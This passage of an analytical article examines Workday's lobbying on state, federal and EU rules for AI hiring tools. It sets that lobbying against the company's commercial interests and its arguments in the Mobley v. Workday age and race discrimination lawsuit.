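The 2024 law would probably have covered the tool. If "substantial factor" had the same meaning as in California's bill, the rating only had to be capable of altering the outcome, and a rating of "good" instead of "fair" was enough to get an application read. The employer would then have had to assess the tool, manage its risks and review it annually.

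The 2026 law probably covers it too. The employer could argue that the tool merely organised applications for a person to review. That argument is weak for the 700, since no person reviewed them, but stronger for the other 299, because a recruiter read every file and the rating had helped those applicants up to that point. The attorney general must issue regulations by 1 January 2027, which may define how much influence is "material".

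Under the new law, the employer would post a notice for applicants to see before it used the tool. Within 30 days of the rejections, it would have to send at least the 700 applicants a plain description of the decision and the tool's role. Those who asked could learn the names of the tool and its developer, correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision.

The last of these rights is weak because it applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If all 700 asked for a review, the employer would have to read 700 applications, which is the work it bought the tool to avoid. Argento and colleagues think employers may have a reasonable argument for refusing when a parallel human process would cost so much that the technology would not be worth having. An applicant could not challenge a refusal under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Penalties run up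 to $20,000 per violation, and the employer gets 60 days to fix a problem if the attorney general thinks it can be fixed.

Workday's general proposals fared unevenly across the two laws:

| Workday's proposal | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only tools that are a controlling factor | Rejected | Rejected |
| Require impact assessments | Adopted | Dropped for employers |
| Separate the responsibilities of developers and deployers | Adopted | Adopted, with liability divided by fault |
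| No new right for individuals to sue | Adopted | Adopted |

The table shows how closely the laws match Workday's position, not how much Workday influenced them. Workday's post on its 2025 priorities listed four states where it had worked directly in 2024, not including Colorado. It planned to add Colorado and Texas in 2025 because Colorado had passed its law. A plan to lobby does not show what the company asked for, and the 2026 law closely follows a bill from the governor's AI policy working group.

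The division of liability could matter more to Workday than the loss of the assessments. The developer is liable for unlawfully discriminatory results if the employer used the tool as the developer intended, marketed or configured it, and otherwise the employer is liable. A contract clause that shifts one side's own liability to the other is void, with a limited exception for unintended uses. Workday's setup instructions make customers responsible for the legal duties arising from their use, but the instructions could not by themselves protect the company from developer liability.

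Marketing a tool as an aid can keep it outside the scope of the model bill. In Colorado, sales material helps determine what the developer is responsible for, and an advertisement describing candidates as "instantly graded" could become evidence of the tool's intended use.

Other states had done less by the time Colorado changed course. Virginia's legislature passed a bill on high-risk AI in February 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it a month later. Argento and colleagues listed only Colorado, California and New York City as having comprehensive AI laws for employers. AB 2930 could not have been the California law they counted, because it had failed in 2024.

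### Congress, preemption and Europe

Congress had passed no comparable law when Colorado acted. The federal bill closest to Workday's proposals is the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. It is based on NIST guidance, and Workday calls itself an "early champion and adopter" of that guidance. The bill had a new number by July 2026, so at least one attempt to pass it had failed. Workday also lobbied on the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, but did not state its position in the filing.

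A federal AI law could preempt (override) state law, so some or all of Colorado's new duties might never apply, depending on the federal law's wording. Workday takes no position on preemption in its 2025 priorities. It promises to work with Congress and the new administration on federal AI governance, and to lobby more in the states. Morse's appeal to Maryland was for states to harmonise their bills with each other, not for Congress to override them. A company that sells the same software in every state would benefit from uniform rules either way, so that interest alone does not show which route Workday prefers.

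Workday claims the most influence over the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The company says it engaged directly for years and is proud to have "constructively shaped the law". It had pressed for international harmonisation and much the same rules as it sought in the United States, and in 2025 it was still lobbying on the secondary legislation to implement the Act. But many companies and governments wanted risk-based rules, and Workday's post identifies no provision that changed because of its work.

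## Workday's trust argument and its commercial interests

On Workday's 2026 podcast, Morse explained this lobbying by saying that people don't use technology they don't trust. Morse argued that government rules help build that trust because people then know what to expect from AI. In the post on its 2025 priorities, Workday called meaningful regulation "necessary to build trust in AI". It also warned that badly designed rules could "stifle transformation", so its claim about trust covers only rules that companies find workable.

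Workday argues that people avoid technology they distrust, that workable rules make them trust it, and that such rules therefore lead to wider use. Morse offered no figures for any of these claims.

### From trust to adoption

Job applicants have the most need to trust hiring software, but they don't choose it, and those who distrust it can only give up the job. Derek Mobley said he applied for jobs by finding a posting on a site such as LinkedIn, clicking through to the employer's Workday page and creating an account, according to a ruling by the federal judge hearing his case (Lin, 2024, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

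The employer decides whether to adopt the tool, and may worry more about lawsuits than about applicants' comfort. A law could therefore increase adoption by reassuring employers, even if applicants stayed as suspicious as before. Applicants' distrust might still affect employers through complaints and court cases.

Worry about AI is common, but it is weak evidence about use, because people can worry about a system and still go through it. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner in which 67% of New Zealanders were concerned about public agencies and businesses using AI to make decisions about people, up from 62% a year earlier. Morse also said on the podcast that "everyone wants to adopt AI", at a time when few American states had comprehensive rules for employers. More trust might have sped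 up adoption, but on Morse's own account employers were not waiting for legislation.

The Mobley case has produced a rough measure of how many employers use Workday's AI features. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court that the plaintiffs' declarations described applications to 112 employers that had enabled a challenged AI feature and nearly 500 that had not, so fewer than one in five had enabled one. These are only the employers the plaintiffs applied to, not a representative sample of Workday's customers, and the figures don't show why so many left the features off. The employers may have distrusted the features, had no need for them, or held back out of legal caution, which clearer rules might reduce.

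The second step, from rules to trust, holds only if the rules change how companies behave or give outsiders reliable information. Otherwise people have no more reason to trust a tool than they had before the law passed. Under Workday's model bill, this would be true of any tool that fell outside the controlling-factor test. For tools the bill covered, an assessment might lead the developer to fix a fault, but the public would rarely see the results.

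Workday publishes an "AI Fact Sheet" stating that it tests for bias, but the Mobley plaintiffs could not obtain the data behind its tests of Candidate Skills Match. A magistrate judge denied their request in May 2026, and Lin let the ruling stand. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, attorney-client privilege protected the data. Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests served to provide legal advice, and that no regulator had received them.

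Claiming privilege is ordinary for a defendant and does not suggest that the results were bad. But an applicant who reads the fact sheet learns only that Workday ran tests.

*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers from the law firm Houston Harbaugh, says Workday would probably have lost the privilege if it had prepared the material for a regulator. This supports Workday's case for legislation, because a compulsory assessment would be harder to keep out of court than a voluntary test. But the newsletter also advises companies to keep tests done for legal advice separate from tests done for compliance, and the duties Workday proposes would not obviously prevent that.

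Rules that earn trust still cost money to follow, so they increase adoption only if the trust is worth more to buyers than the expense. Good rules should also reduce the use of bad tools. For example, employers ought to stop using a tool if an honest assessment found that it marked down older applicants for no good reason. Total adoption is therefore a poor measure of whether a law protects anyone.

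The most ambitious laws have had little time to affect adoption. Colorado's replacement law starts in January 2027, and Morse said the European Union had delayed some of the AI Act's requirements because the underlying standards weren't ready. Scott cites privacy as a precedent, saying it became a routine part of building products after Europe introduced the General Data Protection Regulation. If so, a law changed how companies work, which is the more useful half of Workday's claim, but this doesn't show that customers bought more software as a result.

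### What Workday gains

Workday would benefit from its proposals even if the trust argument were wrong. Uniform state rules would suit its "off the shelf" recruiting product, which all customers buy in the same form and configure themselves, according to Workday's March 2025 court brief. Morse said that Workday's internal AI programme "became the basis" for its advocacy. A law modelled on that programme would require assessments that Workday already performs, while competitors without a similar programme would have to develop them. Customers would take on some of the law's duties.

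Workday also uses compliance as a selling point. Aine Lyons, its deputy general counsel, said on the podcast that the company's early work lets it "reassure our customers that we can comply" with laws such as the AI Act. Morse advised customers to join the policy debate through their own trade associations, partly because they would want to keep "access to these tools". Legislators may then hear much the same points from Workday and its customers.

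Workday's commercial interests don't make the rules bad for applicants. A company that already tests its products has a commercial reason to want its competitors to test theirs, and applicants gain if they do. Workday's motives are easier to judge where its interests and the applicants' diverge. It has generally asked for rules that cost companies less when the question is which tools to cover or who sees the assessments. Its record on lawsuits is more mixed. The 2023 California bill it supported would have let individuals sue, though the defendants would have been the companies deploying the tools, usually Workday's customers.

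Workday extends its trust argument from unfair decisions to lost jobs through its work on skills and labour data, which was already among its 2025 priorities. Morse tells worried officials that the tools "driving some of that change" can also help people cope with it. Workday's Career Hub, for instance, suggests roles, courses and mentors to employees.

Morse complained that American labour-market data can be six months old, and said Workday was working with Senators Hickenlooper and Marshall on a bill to help states report the data. Better statistics would help job seekers who don't use Workday's software.

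Skills-based hiring is closer to Workday's business. Morse said around half of US state governments had removed degree requirements from their job postings but struggled to put skills-based hiring into practice. An employer that stops filtering by degree needs another way to sort applicants, and Workday sells one, Candidate Skills Match. A policy that reassures people about AI and jobs could therefore increase demand for a feature that applicants are challenging in court.

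### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. The main claims are of disparate impact, meaning that the software disadvantages Black, disabled or older applicants whether or not anyone intended it. A claim of sex discrimination came later.

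Workday argued that the federal discrimination laws did not apply to it because they cover employers and employment agencies, and it was a software vendor. In July 2024 Lin agreed that Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But those laws also treat an employer's agent as an employer, and Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated a traditional part of hiring, rejecting applicants, to its tools.

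Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The ruling decided whether Mobley's allegations were enough for the case to continue, not whether they were true. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Workday had lobbied on AI in early 2024, backed Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

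On 16 May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California expanded the age claim. Its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) let applicants aged 40 and over who had applied since 24 September 2020 opt into a collective action. Workday had objected that nobody could belong to the group because the company doesn't make employment recommendations. Judge Lin replied by quoting Workday's own statements, including a web page advertising "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations".

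To belong to the collective, an applicant must have been screened by Workday's AI and received a result other than a recommendation to hire. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected the applicant automatically. A "low" rating could qualify, and Lin left the parties to work out whether any rating below "strong" would. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 applicants, many of the 700 whose files nobody opened could belong to such a collective.

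Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, including applications that its AI did not process. More than 15,000 people had joined the case by November 2026.

On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed. The most important holding, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, is that under that Act Workday would answer directly for its own conduct on an employer's behalf, so its liability does not depend on the customer's. HR Dive reports that Workday did not challenge the assertion that it designed and controlled the tools from its California headquarters. Lin struck out one plaintiff's new race claim and a theory that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the tools to hire its own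 staff, neither of which the plaintiffs had permission to add.

A week earlier, Lin had called Workday's argument against applying California law "odd". Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge thought the argument would expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, the kind of patchwork Workday's policy team has spent years trying to avoid. Lin later refused to let the company appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

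The plaintiffs have now asked to bring nationwide class actions as well. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed that request (docket entry 449) and asked Lin to break up the age collective (entry 450). Bot Mutiny quotes both filings. Workday argues that the classes would "sweep in millions of applicants" at hundreds of employers, and that the three challenged features came from two companies and used different training data. For most people who joined the age collective, it says, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored them.

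Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and the court had declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom explains that the customer data sits in password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely accessing. The missing analysis weakens the plaintiffs' case but does not show that the tools are fair.

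Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nobody has proved any of the discrimination claims, and Workday denies liability.

### "The employer decides" in court and in legislatures

In its November filing, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Its policy team also tells legislators that employers make the decisions, but draws different conclusions from that claim.

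| | In court | In policy work |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the hiring decision | The customer | The customer |
| Who controls applicants' data | The customer | The customer |
| What the software does | Does not recommend or screen candidates | Can pose a high risk when used in hiring |
| What the developer owes | No liability for the challenged decisions | An assessment of its own, and information for the customer |
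| Who sees the developer's tests | Its lawyers and those who need them for legal advice | A regulator, on request |

Workday can consistently argue that existing discrimination law should not reach software vendors and that a new law should give them limited duties. Its two accounts of what its software does are harder to reconcile. On the podcast, Morse said that an AI mistake in hiring calls for more scrutiny and testing than a poor Netflix recommendation. That is sensible if the software influences who gets hired, but lawmakers have much less reason to worry about software that neither recommends nor screens anyone.

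Workday answered in the 2025 brief that employers can review every application individually and ignore the AI's output. It says the software automatically rejects applicants only under conditions the customer has set, such as an unwillingness to relocate, and that this feature does not involve AI. Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, sides with Workday and calls it "absolutely wrong" to blame the vendor until AI hires people without human involvement or control.

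Lin replied that the claim concerns software "participating in the decision-making process", which covers more than automatic rejection. A tool can participate in a decision without being the controlling factor. If the plaintiffs prove what they allege, the same tool could fall outside the law Workday proposes and still make the company liable under discrimination laws from the 1960s.
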